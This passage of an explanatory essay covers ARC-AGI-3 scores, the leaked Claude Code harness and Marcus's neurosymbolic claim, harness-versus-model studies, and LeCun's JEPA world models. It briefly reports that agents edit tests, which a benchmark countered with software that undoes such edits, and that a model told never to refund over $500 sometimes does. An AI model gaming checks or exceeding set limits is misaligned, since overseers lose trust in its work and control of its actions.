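In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving guards, and another that compared its predictions with what happened on screen. This is close to Chollet's idea of a neural network guiding a search for programs, except that the model wrote its own tools.

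LeCun and Browning had predicted that networks could learn to use symbols, and Astra's notes support that prediction. Marcus can still point out that the notes and programs were explicit and external to the network. Neither the notation nor the high score shows whether the network itself represents variables the way he thinks reliable reasoning requires.

### Do the scores refute Chollet?

Since Astra, several other models have reached or come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's table for November 2026 lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table doesn't name the harness, but it lists Astra at 99.95%, so these scores aren't comparable with the 62.7%.

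Chollet's defenders can argue that the companies trained their models on similar puzzles. Developers can have a model invent puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes this happened with the first two versions, whether by accident or on purpose. It cites as evidence Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. Those are the benchmark's standard colours for those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned colours or ARC-AGI.

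The published scores also show that success on the earlier puzzles need not carry over. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 perform almost equally on the first two versions but not on the third:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |

Different harnesses might explain part of this gap. But if the same model can do almost nothing in a simple game, its 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 probably doesn't measure a general ability to work out new rules.

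Something similar may have happened with ARC-AGI-3 after its format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 result with its performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness and roughly tied with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that trails it by 30 points on ARC-AGI-2. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what Anthropic trained on. There is no comparable evidence about Astra.

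Training matters because ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a system takes during the test. With the Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. But Chollet's 2019 definition also counts all its earlier experience against it, and that experience was far greater than any person's. The best scores are therefore compatible with his definition, which is hard to refute with any score as long as companies keep their training data secret.

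Chollet's side expected that larger text-trained LLMs would not solve ARC-AGI-1 without extra work on each puzzle, and this has held up. ARC Prize also expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even when they could finish the games, but it now says this was wrong for the leading models. Success also did not require the explicit program search Chollet proposed. Reasoning models do propose and test rules, but they learned to do this through training, which fits Sutton's recommendation of search and learning at least as well as it fits Chollet's proposal.

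Chollet and his colleagues call Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but do not claim it is human-level general intelligence, which they had said at the launch a perfect score would not prove. ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules, clear goals and no chance events, and they are considering tests of open-ended invention next. The first result on any new test will be the most informative, because it comes before developers can train for it. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 were all 0.5% or lower, and six months later Astra had almost solved it.

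## Coding agents: is the program around the model symbolic AI?

The harnesses that ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra mainly relayed and stored information. Coding agents often have much larger harnesses. A coding agent is an LLM connected to software that lets it read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a March 2026 update, exposing about 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source. Marcus took the leaked code as proof that the industry had adopted neurosymbolic AI without admitting it.

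### One bug fix, step by step

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the program as a simple loop that calls the model, runs tools and repeats. Ozaki's *Reading the Design Space of a Production AI Agent* follows that paper's example through the loop, starting with a user who types "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts". A test is a short program that checks whether other code gives the right result. Suppose a login session should expire at 60 minutes, but the code only rejects sessions where *age* > 60, so a session exactly 60 minutes old still works.

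1. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model can't run anything itself, so it replies with a request to run the test.
3. The harness checks this request against its permission rules. If it refuses, it tells the model why, and the model can try something safer.
4. The harness runs the test and adds the error message to the conversation.
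5. Over the next few rounds, the model asks to read the login code, finds the comparison, and asks to change it to *age* ≥ 60.
6. The model asks to run the test again, and it passes.
7. The model replies in ordinary text without requesting a tool, so the loop ends.

During a long job, the conversation may become too long for the model to read at once. The harness first makes cuts that take little computation, such as removing very long tool outputs, and has the model write a summary only if those cuts aren't enough.

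In *98% of Claude Code Is Not AI*, Greyling points out that the harness has no explicit planner or decision tree. It also doesn't search through alternatives as AlphaZero does. In this example, the model chose every step, and the harness contained no information about login sessions.

### Marcus's argument from the leaked code

Marcus called Claude Code the biggest advance in AI since the LLM and wrote that it is better "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. His evidence was the file print.ts, which he described as a 3,167-line "kernel" at the program's center. Much of it is an if-then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He argued that Anthropic wrote this part in the style of classical symbolic AI because LLMs are too erratic when a pattern has to be exactly right.

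However, print.ts is a poor example. The 3,167 lines are a single function. According to Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, a programmer found that it contains a run loop, but also code for handling interruptions, limiting the rate of requests, logging in to Amazon's cloud service, loading plugins and switching models. Nearly all of this is routine work for any large program. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) locates the main agent loop in a different file, query.ts, which has 1,729 lines.

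The 486 branch points don't measure reasoning either. *Claude Code Source Leak* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the number as the code's cyclomatic complexity, a standard software measure that rises with each point where a program can take different paths. Programmers usually treat a high value as a warning that code will be hard to test. Tech Trenches cites the same number as evidence of bad engineering, and Marcus himself calls the symbolic part "a mess".

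The leaked code does contain some hand-written pattern matching. To detect frustrated users, Claude Code looks for words such as "horrible" and "awful". But this example doesn't fit Marcus's explanation, because defenders of the word list said it was faster and cheaper than calling a model. The list is probably less accurate than a model, since it would also flag a happy user who writes "that horrible bug is finally gone".

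### What the 98.4% counted

A figure that seems to support Marcus soon spread more widely than his article. Semafor quoted *Dive into Claude Code*, by researchers at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi and University College London, as putting "AI decision logic" at 1.6% of the code and "operational infrastructure" at 98.4%. The researchers took this figure from a community analysis of the leaked source, as Ruiz also notes in *Claude Code shows that AI agents are more engineering than magic*. Ozaki adds that they labelled it a "Tier C" estimate and that it is a count of lines.

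The count also leaves out the model, because the leak exposed the harness's code but not Claude's weights. The 1.6% is the share of that code that deals with AI decisions, about 8,000 of 512,000 lines. If Anthropic replaced Claude with a much weaker model, that share would stay the same, but the agent would be nearly useless.

The surrounding code isn't purely symbolic. Liu and colleagues report that the permission system includes a machine-learning classifier, and the harness's last resort for shortening a conversation is to have a model summarize it. The study does establish that most of the code handles permissions, memory, extensions and the division of work between copies of the model.

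### Does every program count?

An Infobae column from November 2026 answers Marcus by comparing coding agents with the expert systems of the 1980s. In a coding agent, the model supplies the specialist knowledge that used to be in the rules, while the harness manages permissions, tools and memory and has no knowledge of the subject built in. XCON's rules worked only for computer orders, whereas Claude Code can use the same loop to repair a login page or a tax calculator. Sutton objected mainly to hand-built knowledge, and the harness is mostly hand-built machinery.

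People give coding agents some knowledge by hand. *Decoding the Configuration of AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes the Claude.md files in which programmers explain a project's folders, preferred style and test commands. They write these files in ordinary language and don't need a formal one like Cyc's CycL. But the model may not follow the instructions, so Anthropic puts rules that must always hold into the permission system instead.

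A broader objection is that all software contains conditionals. Marcus counts a model that runs code as neurosymbolic because the code performs an important part of the task, and Infobae reports that he regards symbolic AI as just computer programming. By that standard, even a plain chatbot is neurosymbolic, because an ordinary program calls the network, adds the chosen token to the text, and repeats until the network outputs an end token. GPT-2 worked this way too, yet in 2020 Marcus used it as his example of what goes wrong without symbols. Calling both GPT-2 and Claude Code neurosymbolic can't explain why Claude Code is so much better.

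A narrower definition would require the symbolic part to carry out or check steps in solving the user's problem. Claude Code would often still qualify, because compilers and tests check a program exactly, much as Lean checks a proof. There is some evidence that these checks help. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents' odds of solving a task were roughly twice as high if they ran a test after their last edit. This held for all three models studied, after allowing for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run. But this is only a correlation, and a model may be more likely to run a final test when the work is going well.

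Marcus's argument is strongest for rules that must never be broken. Infobae gives the example of a refund assistant. A model told never to refund more than $500 will sometimes do it anyway, but a limit in the payment program applies to every refund. The column also cites a 2024 OpenAI test in which a model had to answer in an exact format. The model succeeded 93% of the time with training alone and 100% with a programmed constraint added. In designing a benchmark, Dan and colleagues likewise replaced a "do not edit tests" instruction with software that undoes such edits.

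Marcus also tells critics that he doesn't want symbols to replace neural networks. According to Infobae, he called in 2022 for "not deep learning alone (nor symbols alone)", and Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* summarises his position in 2026 as symbolic techniques alongside neural networks. This is a fair correction, and it means the fact that Claude does most of the reasoning doesn't by itself refute him. But it doesn't answer the objection that his definition is too broad.

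It is also unclear how successful Marcus considers Claude Code. In April, he called it a "massive vindication" and the first of the four steps he had proposed in 2020, with knowledge, reasoning and world models still to come. By November, according to Infobae, he was calling the programming that companies add around their models "patches" and saying that "we have to start from scratch". The two views are compatible if Claude Code is the wrong kind of hybrid, but then its success is weak evidence for the kind he wants.

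### One model, several harnesses

Experiments can separate the model's contribution from that of the program around it, the harness, better than reading the source code can. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks from real software projects. One harness, mini-swe-agent, is about 100 lines long and gives the model a single tool, the command line. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

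| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of harness 0.3%. The task itself explained 32%, and most of the rest was variation between individual runs. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

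Both percentages are small partly because the models solved nearly everything. They also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers picked, and adding a model from 2023 would have made the model's share much larger. More importantly, every harness in the study had a loop and let the model run commands, so the 0.3% measures only the difference between three working harnesses. It doesn't measure the effect of removing the harness, which would leave the model unable to open the files.

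The minimal harness results are still awkward for Marcus. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks with about 100 lines of code around it, while Claude Sonnet 5 solved 93.2% inside Claude Code. An agent can therefore do this kind of work very well without hundreds of thousands of lines of symbolic code, although the comparison doesn't show that the smaller harness is better, because the models differ. Much of Claude Code handles permissions, extensions and long sessions, which this kind of benchmark barely tests.

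A smaller study is less favorable to the model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Changing the harness moved the success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and changing the model moved it by 4 to 10. With so few tasks, most of the differences between harnesses could be due to chance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, although the harnesses may count tokens differently.

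*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects much larger effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness called SWE-Agent and 34% in another called HAL Generalist. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. These results show that a bad harness can greatly lower a good model's score, but they don't show that a good harness needs a lot of symbolic machinery. In another case from the paper, an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from 15 to two.

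### Do stronger models need less around them?

If symbolic code makes up for a weakness of neural networks, and scaling is removing that weakness, then better models should gain less from elaborate harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, provides some evidence for this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The second range overstates the harness's effect, because the lowest score came from Opus 4 and at least one higher score came from Opus 4.5.

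The survey also reports that, with mini-SWE-agent as the fixed harness, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 raised the score by 24 points, from 52.8% to 76.8%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, the best harness beat the worst by 20 points. So in 2025, a well-chosen harness could raise the score almost as much as a better model could, but the difference between harnesses then shrank as the models improved.

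Dan and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the harness mattered most for Inkling, the weakest of their three models. Inkling solved between 21 and 32 of the 51 hardest tasks depending on the harness, while GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44. But Inkling did worse in Pi than in the 100-line harness, so more structure didn't always help. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, also finds that performance is robust across harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and mini-SWE.

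Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes unnecessary instructions and code with each new model. According to Infobae, he said nearly everything left, apart from the visual interface, is security, permissions and automatic checks on the code. If he is right, the team is removing the parts that directed the model's work and keeping the hard rules, where Marcus's case is strongest.

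Codex has moved the other way. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, reports that Codex originally let the model organise the work but has since added a planning mode and fixed roles for its helper agents. It also says Claude Code enforces phases of research, synthesis, implementation and verification, which is hard to reconcile with Greyling's claim that the harness contains no planner. Better models may need less guidance on a single bug fix, but companies keep adding structure so that the same models can take on longer jobs. The harness still matters a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, where Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% in the minimal harness and 99.1% in the adapted one.

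A better experiment would put several generations of models in the same small harness and remove one ability at a time, starting with the special editing tools, then running tests, then running any code. If each removal hurt newer models less, this would support the view that scaling can replace the symbolic parts. If newer models still did much worse without tests or code, Marcus would be right that neural networks need exact software beside them, though that software could be general-purpose. To support his larger programme, researchers would have to add something closer to what he proposed in 2020, such as an explicit model of what the user's program is doing, and show that it helps more than switching to the next generation of LLM.

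## LeCun's world models: a designed architecture with learned contents

Since 2020, Marcus has wanted AI systems to have an explicit model of the situation. LeCun also thinks they lack a model of the situation, but he wants people to design only the system's parts and the connections between them. A network would learn everything the system knows about the world.

In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun complained that everyone is building agents that act in the world, but that almost none of these agents can predict what their actions will do (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He accepts that LLMs are useful, and told Wired that they are getting really good at writing code (cited in The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*).

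Code may be a special case, because a coding agent can change a line, run the test and undo the change if the test fails. A robot can't undo tipping over a glass of water, so it needs much more to predict the effects of its actions.

### Do errors pile up?

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is a short calculation. Suppose each step of an answer goes wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The chance that all *n* steps are right is then

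*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01, this gives 37% for 100 steps, as in Cyc's long arguments, and 0.004% (about one in 23,000) for 1,000 steps. The arithmetic is correct, but both assumptions are doubtful.

Errors are often not independent. Suppose a model makes no errors in nine answers out of ten, but misreads the question in the other one and gets 10% of the steps wrong. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet about 90% of its answers are perfect at either length. A wrong step also doesn't have to ruin the answer, because a reasoning model can detect a contradiction and go back, and a coding agent can run a test. The table shows how much clustered errors and error correction matter.

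| Assumption (average error rate 1% per step) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no correction | 37% | 0.004% |
| All errors fall in one answer out of ten | 90% | 90% |
| Independent errors, 90% caught and repaired | 90% | 37% |
| Independent errors, 99% caught and repaired | 99% | 90% |

The chance of success still falls exponentially in the last two rows, only later, so LeCun is right that an LLM needs very good checking for very long tasks. But such checking is possible, since MAKER's voting got a small LLM through over a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. Dependence between errors can also make the chance of success lower than the formula predicts. The models in Apple's experiment seem to have made mistakes more often as the puzzles got longer.

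The argument also applies to LeCun's alternative. He helped develop LeWorldModel, a small world model that predicts one state after another. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LeWorldModel* that the model's errors accumulate as it predicts further ahead. They address this by carrying out part of a plan, observing the result and planning again. If this is a fair remedy for a world model, it is also fair for an LLM agent.

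### Search and unfamiliar questions

LeCun also objects that a pure LLM doesn't search, and that generating many answers and picking the best is only a primitive substitute. LeWorldModel's planner works in a similar way, by generating candidates and selecting among them. It generates 300 random sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the best 30. It then generates 300 more sequences similar to those, and in one task it repeats this up to 30 times. Its advantages over the method LeCun criticizes are that it scores each candidate by its predicted consequences and starts each round from the best sequences from the last.

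LeCun also complains, in LeCun and Manyika, that systems can fail on questions that differ from those in training. Developers pay experts to write model answers, he says, and this becomes extremely expensive as the range of questions grows. There will always be unusual questions nobody prepared for, and a system that looked smart can look stupid when it meets one. Inkling 2 Small fits this description well, since it scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 3% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 do not fit it, because no expert could have written the answers to open problems in advance. LeCun notes that a program can check code and proofs. His complaint is therefore most convincing for tasks where checking is hard or slow, which include most manual work.

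### How much does a child see?

LeCun also likes to compare the text that LLMs train on with what a small child sees. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes per second, the total is

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A large LLM's training set of 30 trillion tokens, more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, comes to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes at about 3 bytes per token. A child takes in about as much data through the eyes in four years. LeCun concludes that text alone cannot be enough for human-level intelligence.

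The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, and at 20 megabytes per second the child would be ahead by a factor of more than ten. A bigger problem is that bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while writers leave out nearly everything they think obvious or unimportant. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason about objects, although LeCun could reply that they learn a great deal through touch.

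Video models provide a more direct test. V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. That is over 60 times the hours the four-year-old has been awake, yet the child is far better at handling unfamiliar objects. The amount of visual data therefore can't be the whole explanation. Children also choose what to look at and pick things up, and evolution gave them a start, as Amodei pointed out about language. Or the child's way of learning may be better, as LeCun believes.

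*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) makes the same point without counting bytes. An adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, whereas a self-driving system might need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast is dangerous. LeCun attributes the difference to what the adolescent already knows about how objects move. This is a good argument for learning a world model before learning a skill, but it doesn't show that the model has to come from a new kind of network.

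### The six modules

LeCun's paper proposes a complete design for an agent. People choose the modules and how they connect, and training determines the contents of most modules.

| Module | Job | Designed by people | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | What it connects to | How to encode what the sensors detect |
| World model | Fills in missing information and predicts future states | What it connects to | How the world behaves |
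| Cost | Scores how bad a state is | The intrinsic cost, such as pain, hunger or curiosity | The critic, which predicts future intrinsic costs |
| Actor | Proposes actions | The procedure that searches for a good plan | A policy that can act without planning |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | How it stores and retrieves them | Its contents, which change as the agent runs |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task | What it connects to | How to adjust them |

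Suppose a robot has to move a full cup of coffee to a spot 30 centimetres away. It considers two three-step plans. The cost of a state is the remaining distance in units of 10 centimetres, plus 5 if coffee has spilled.

- **Fast plan:** the world model predicts distances of 1, 0 and 0, with a spill in the first step. The total cost is 6 + 5 + 5 = 16.
- **Slow plan:** it predicts distances of 2, 1 and 0, with no spill. The total cost is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.

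The actor picks the slow plan, carries out the first step, looks at the cup again and makes a new plan. LeCun acknowledges that engineers have controlled machines this way for decades, under the name model-predictive control. His proposal differs in having the agent learn the model and part of the cost function, instead of getting them from an engineer.

Planning like this for every movement would be slow. LeCun therefore proposes training the policy to copy the actions that planning produces, so the agent can later perform a familiar task without planning. AlphaZero's network learns from its search in much the same way.

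LeCun's design has much the same parts as Sutton's preferred agent, but the two men differ more about how the agent should learn. Sutton stresses acting and being corrected by the result, while LeCun wants the agent to learn as much as possible by watching, because real-world trials are expensive and dangerous. Unlike Marcus, LeCun builds in no axioms about space or containers. He also requires every module to pass on the training signal, and he and Browning doubted that hard-coded rules could do this.

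Some hand-built knowledge remains in the intrinsic cost, because people write it and training never changes it. LeCun thinks that stating an objective is much easier than programming a whole behaviour, and that it also works in conditions the programmer didn't foresee. He told Newsweek of such systems that "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", according to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*.

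That claim is too strong, because the agent pursues only what the cost measures and relies on its own predictions to do so. If the world model wrongly predicts that the fast plan won't spill the coffee, the agent will choose it. The cost is also hard to write. In the example, someone has to program "plus 5 if coffee has spilled", but the cost module receives a learned list of numbers from perception, and before training nobody knows which numbers will represent a spill. LeWorldModel avoids this problem by using a picture of the goal. Its cost is the distance between the predicted list of numbers and the list for that picture. A picture can show where the cup should end up, but it is poorly suited to expressing other conditions, such as not waking the baby.

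The configurator is the least developed module. LeCun left open how it would learn to break a long task into smaller goals, the ability most needed for planning a journey or a research project. He regarded training the world model as the main obstacle for the coming decades, and most work since has focused on that.

### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

An obvious way to learn a world model is to show a network the beginning of a video and have it predict the next frame. LeCun worked on this for about ten years and found it much harder than predicting text.

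Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge falls to the left in half of the training videos and to the right in the other half. A pixel on the left is white (1) when the ball lands there and black (0) otherwise. If training penalises squared error, the best prediction for that pixel is 0.5, and so is the best prediction for the matching pixel on the right. The network therefore predicts two grey balls, which none of the videos show. An LLM can handle this kind of uncertainty by giving each possible next word a probability, but there are too many possible next frames to list.

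LeCun's answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It encodes two views of the same thing, such as two successive frames or two parts of a picture, and predicts one encoding from the other. For a robot, the views are the current frame *o*ₜ and the next one, and the predictor also receives the action *a*ₜ:

*z*ₜ = enc(*o*ₜ)

*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ = pred(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

*L* = ‖*ẑ*ₜ₊₁ − *z*ₜ₊₁‖²

The loss *L* compares two lists of numbers, not pixels. In LeWorldModel each list has 192 numbers, while a frame has about 150,000 colour values, so the encoder can leave out whatever it can't predict. It might record that the ball will be at the bottom, but not on which side. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules.

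Leaving things out is risky because the robot may need to know the side. LeCun's 2022 design therefore allows the world model to make several predictions for the same situation, while LeWorldModel makes only one.

MuZero had already shown that a world model can be useful without reproducing what the system observes. But MuZero learned from moves, results and rewards, and a JEPA has to learn without them.

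### Why constant encodings are a problem

Without rewards or pixels to match, a JEPA has an easy way to cheat. Suppose the encoder gives every frame the same list of numbers **c**, and the predictor always outputs **c**. Then

*L* = ‖**c** − **c**‖² = 0

No loss can be lower, so training tends to push the model toward this outcome, which researchers call collapse. A collapsed model is useless for planning because every plan appears to lead exactly to the goal. A network that predicts pixels can't collapse in this way, because the pixels it has to match are fixed.

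V-JEPA 2 takes its targets from a second copy of the encoder, which slowly follows the first and can't be adjusted directly by the loss. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that the theory behind it is poorly understood. DINO-WM uses a fixed encoder already trained on about 124 million pictures. That encoder can't collapse, but it also can't learn to encode anything new.

VICReg, which LeCun and two colleagues introduced in 2022, adds penalties to the loss. One applies when any number in the encoding varies too little from frame to frame. This rules out a constant encoding, but all 192 numbers could still be copies of a single one, so a second penalty applies when the numbers vary together. Here is how it works for four frames and encodings of two numbers:

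| Encodings of the four frames | Varies too little? | Numbers repeat each other? |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), (3, 3), (3, 3), (3, 3) | Yes, penalty | No |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | No | Yes, penalty |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | No | No |

Only the third row avoids both penalties, and it is also the only one that tells all four frames apart.

This approach is hard to tune. PLDM, a world model based on VICReg, has seven terms in its loss and six weights to set. Trying ten values for each weight would take a million training runs. Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations on one task and used the best one for all the other tasks.

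LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in 2025, replaces these penalties with a single one. It pushes the encodings towards a standard bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so the program picks random directions, 1,024 of them in LeWorldModel, and looks at the encodings along each one. In every direction the values should form an ordinary bell curve. A mathematical theorem guarantees that if this holds in all directions, the whole cloud of encodings has the right shape. A constant encoding gives a single spike in every direction, so the penalty is large. The complete loss for LeWorldModel is

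*L* = prediction error + *λ* · (average distance from a bell curve)

and *λ* is the only weight that needs tuning.

The bell curve is an inductive bias that doesn't suit every problem. LeWorldModel did worse than both PLDM and DINO-WM on a test task of moving a dot between two rooms, where two numbers are enough to describe the situation. Maes and colleagues suspect that it is difficult to spread such a simple world over 192 dimensions. However, they could read the dot's position from LeWorldModel's encodings almost perfectly, so the information was there. The distances between encodings, which the planner relies on, may have been misleading.

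### What the robots can do

After its million hours of video, V-JEPA 2 trained on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms to learn to predict the effects of actions. Meta then used it to control arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. Meta reported that the robots succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. But people gave the system pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the object, so it didn't have to work out the order of the steps. It was also sensitive to the camera's position.

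LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters. It trains separately for each of four simulated tasks, taking a few hours on one graphics chip.

| Task | Training data | LeWorldModel's result |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 20,000 expert recordings | Better than PLDM and DINO-WM |
| Move a two-jointed arm to a target | 10,000 recordings | Better than both |
| Pick up a cube and place it | 10,000 recordings | Slightly worse than DINO-WM |
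| Move a dot between two rooms | 10,000 recordings | Worse than both |

In the block task, its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's. It also planned in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM, mainly because it encodes each frame with about 200 times fewer tokens.

These tasks are short. In the tests that Maes and colleagues describe in detail, they took a starting point from a recording and used a picture from 25 steps later as the goal, so the goal was always nearby and reachable. A whole recording of the block task averages 196 steps. They name short planning horizons as a limitation, along with the need for recordings that cover the environment well and include the actions.

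They also examined what the model had learned. A simple formula could recover the block's position from the encoding with a correlation of 0.99, and its angle with 0.90. In the cube task, the gripper's angle (0.12) and the joints' speed (0.10) were almost missing from the encoding. A single frame doesn't show speed directly, but DINO-WM's encodings still reached 0.83 for the angle and 0.76 for the speed. Learning from millions of varied pictures evidently helps capture details that a small model trained on one task misses.

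In another test, an object suddenly jumped to a random place partway through a video. LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply in all three environments tested, while a sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. So the model had learned that objects move continuously, which is roughly the kind of assumption about space and objects that Marcus wanted to build in. This result suggests that a network can learn at least one such assumption from video, though only for a few objects in a small simulated world.

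A newer model claims better results. *UniJEPA* (2026) uses one predictor both for changes in a picture's appearance and for the effects of actions, and compares itself with the earlier models:

| Model | Planning success | Relative planning speed |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 71.2% | 8× |
| DINO-WM | 74.6% | 12× |
| LeWorldModel | 68.9% | 48× |
| UniJEPA | 75.8% | 44× |

The developers made this comparison themselves, and the speeds look inconsistent. Maes and colleagues measured LeWorldModel at 48 times the speed of DINO-WM, but in this table it is only four times as fast. The differences in success are also small. The 2026 models are mostly simpler and faster than V-JEPA 2, but the table doesn't show that they can do much more.

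JEPA can also work inside an LLM. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) treats an English description and the matching code as two views of the same thing. It adds a JEPA loss to the usual next-token training and reports better results with four families of language models. This suggests that the two approaches may end up in the same system, although LeCun considers LLMs a dead end.

### World models that generate images

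Other researchers continued to predict images, with considerable success. Dreamer, a series of systems led by Danijar Hafner, learns a model of a game and then does most of its trial and error inside that model. The earlier versions learned their internal state partly by reconstructing the picture on the screen. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned from recordings of *Minecraft* without playing the game during training, and it sometimes obtained diamonds. That takes thousands of actions, while LeWorldModel's tests cover a few dozen. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Dreamer, unlike LeWorldModel, also learns from rewards. Still, predicting images has not prevented Dreamer from planning ahead.

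Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world from a written description, and a user can walk around in it for a few minutes. Mint's *Bots in the real world* reports that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent all released world models of their own within two weeks in spring 2026, and that World Labs, founded by the vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, had raised $1 billion.

These systems get around the problem of the two grey balls by choosing one outcome. If the model is run twice, the ball may fall left once and right once. LeCun is right that nobody can write down the probability of every possible frame, but a generator can produce a frame without doing so, just as a person can have a conversation without listing all possible ones. He can fairly object that generators waste computation on irrelevant details, such as the wallpaper behind a cup when a robot only needs to predict whether the cup will fall.

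Tests of V-JEPA 2 support this objection. Choosing an action took about 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and about four minutes with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, and V-JEPA 2 also succeeded more often. Meta ran these tests on its own model, though, and video generators have improved since. They also have uses that a JEPA lacks. People can see from a generated video what the model predicts, and companies can use generated worlds for games or for training robots. With a JEPA, researchers have to train a separate decoder to turn its representations into pictures. When Maes and colleagues did so, the pictures showed the scene correctly but lost details such as the angle of the gripper.

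Both kinds of model learn nearly all their knowledge of the world from data, so the dispute is about what the network should predict. A fair experiment would train both on the same videos with the same computing power, then have them control the same robots on tasks lasting several minutes.

LLMs may also be able to build world models. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This counts against LeCun's claim that almost no agents can predict the results of their actions. However, the games have fixed rules and no chance events, so a few lines of code can describe them completely. LeCun's argument for learned, abstract predictions is much stronger for something like the movement of a crumpled shirt, which nobody can describe that way.

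### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. In March 2026 the company announced raising $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Investors included Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures. The sum is large for a company without a product, though LeCun puts the investment in LLMs at hundreds of billions of dollars.

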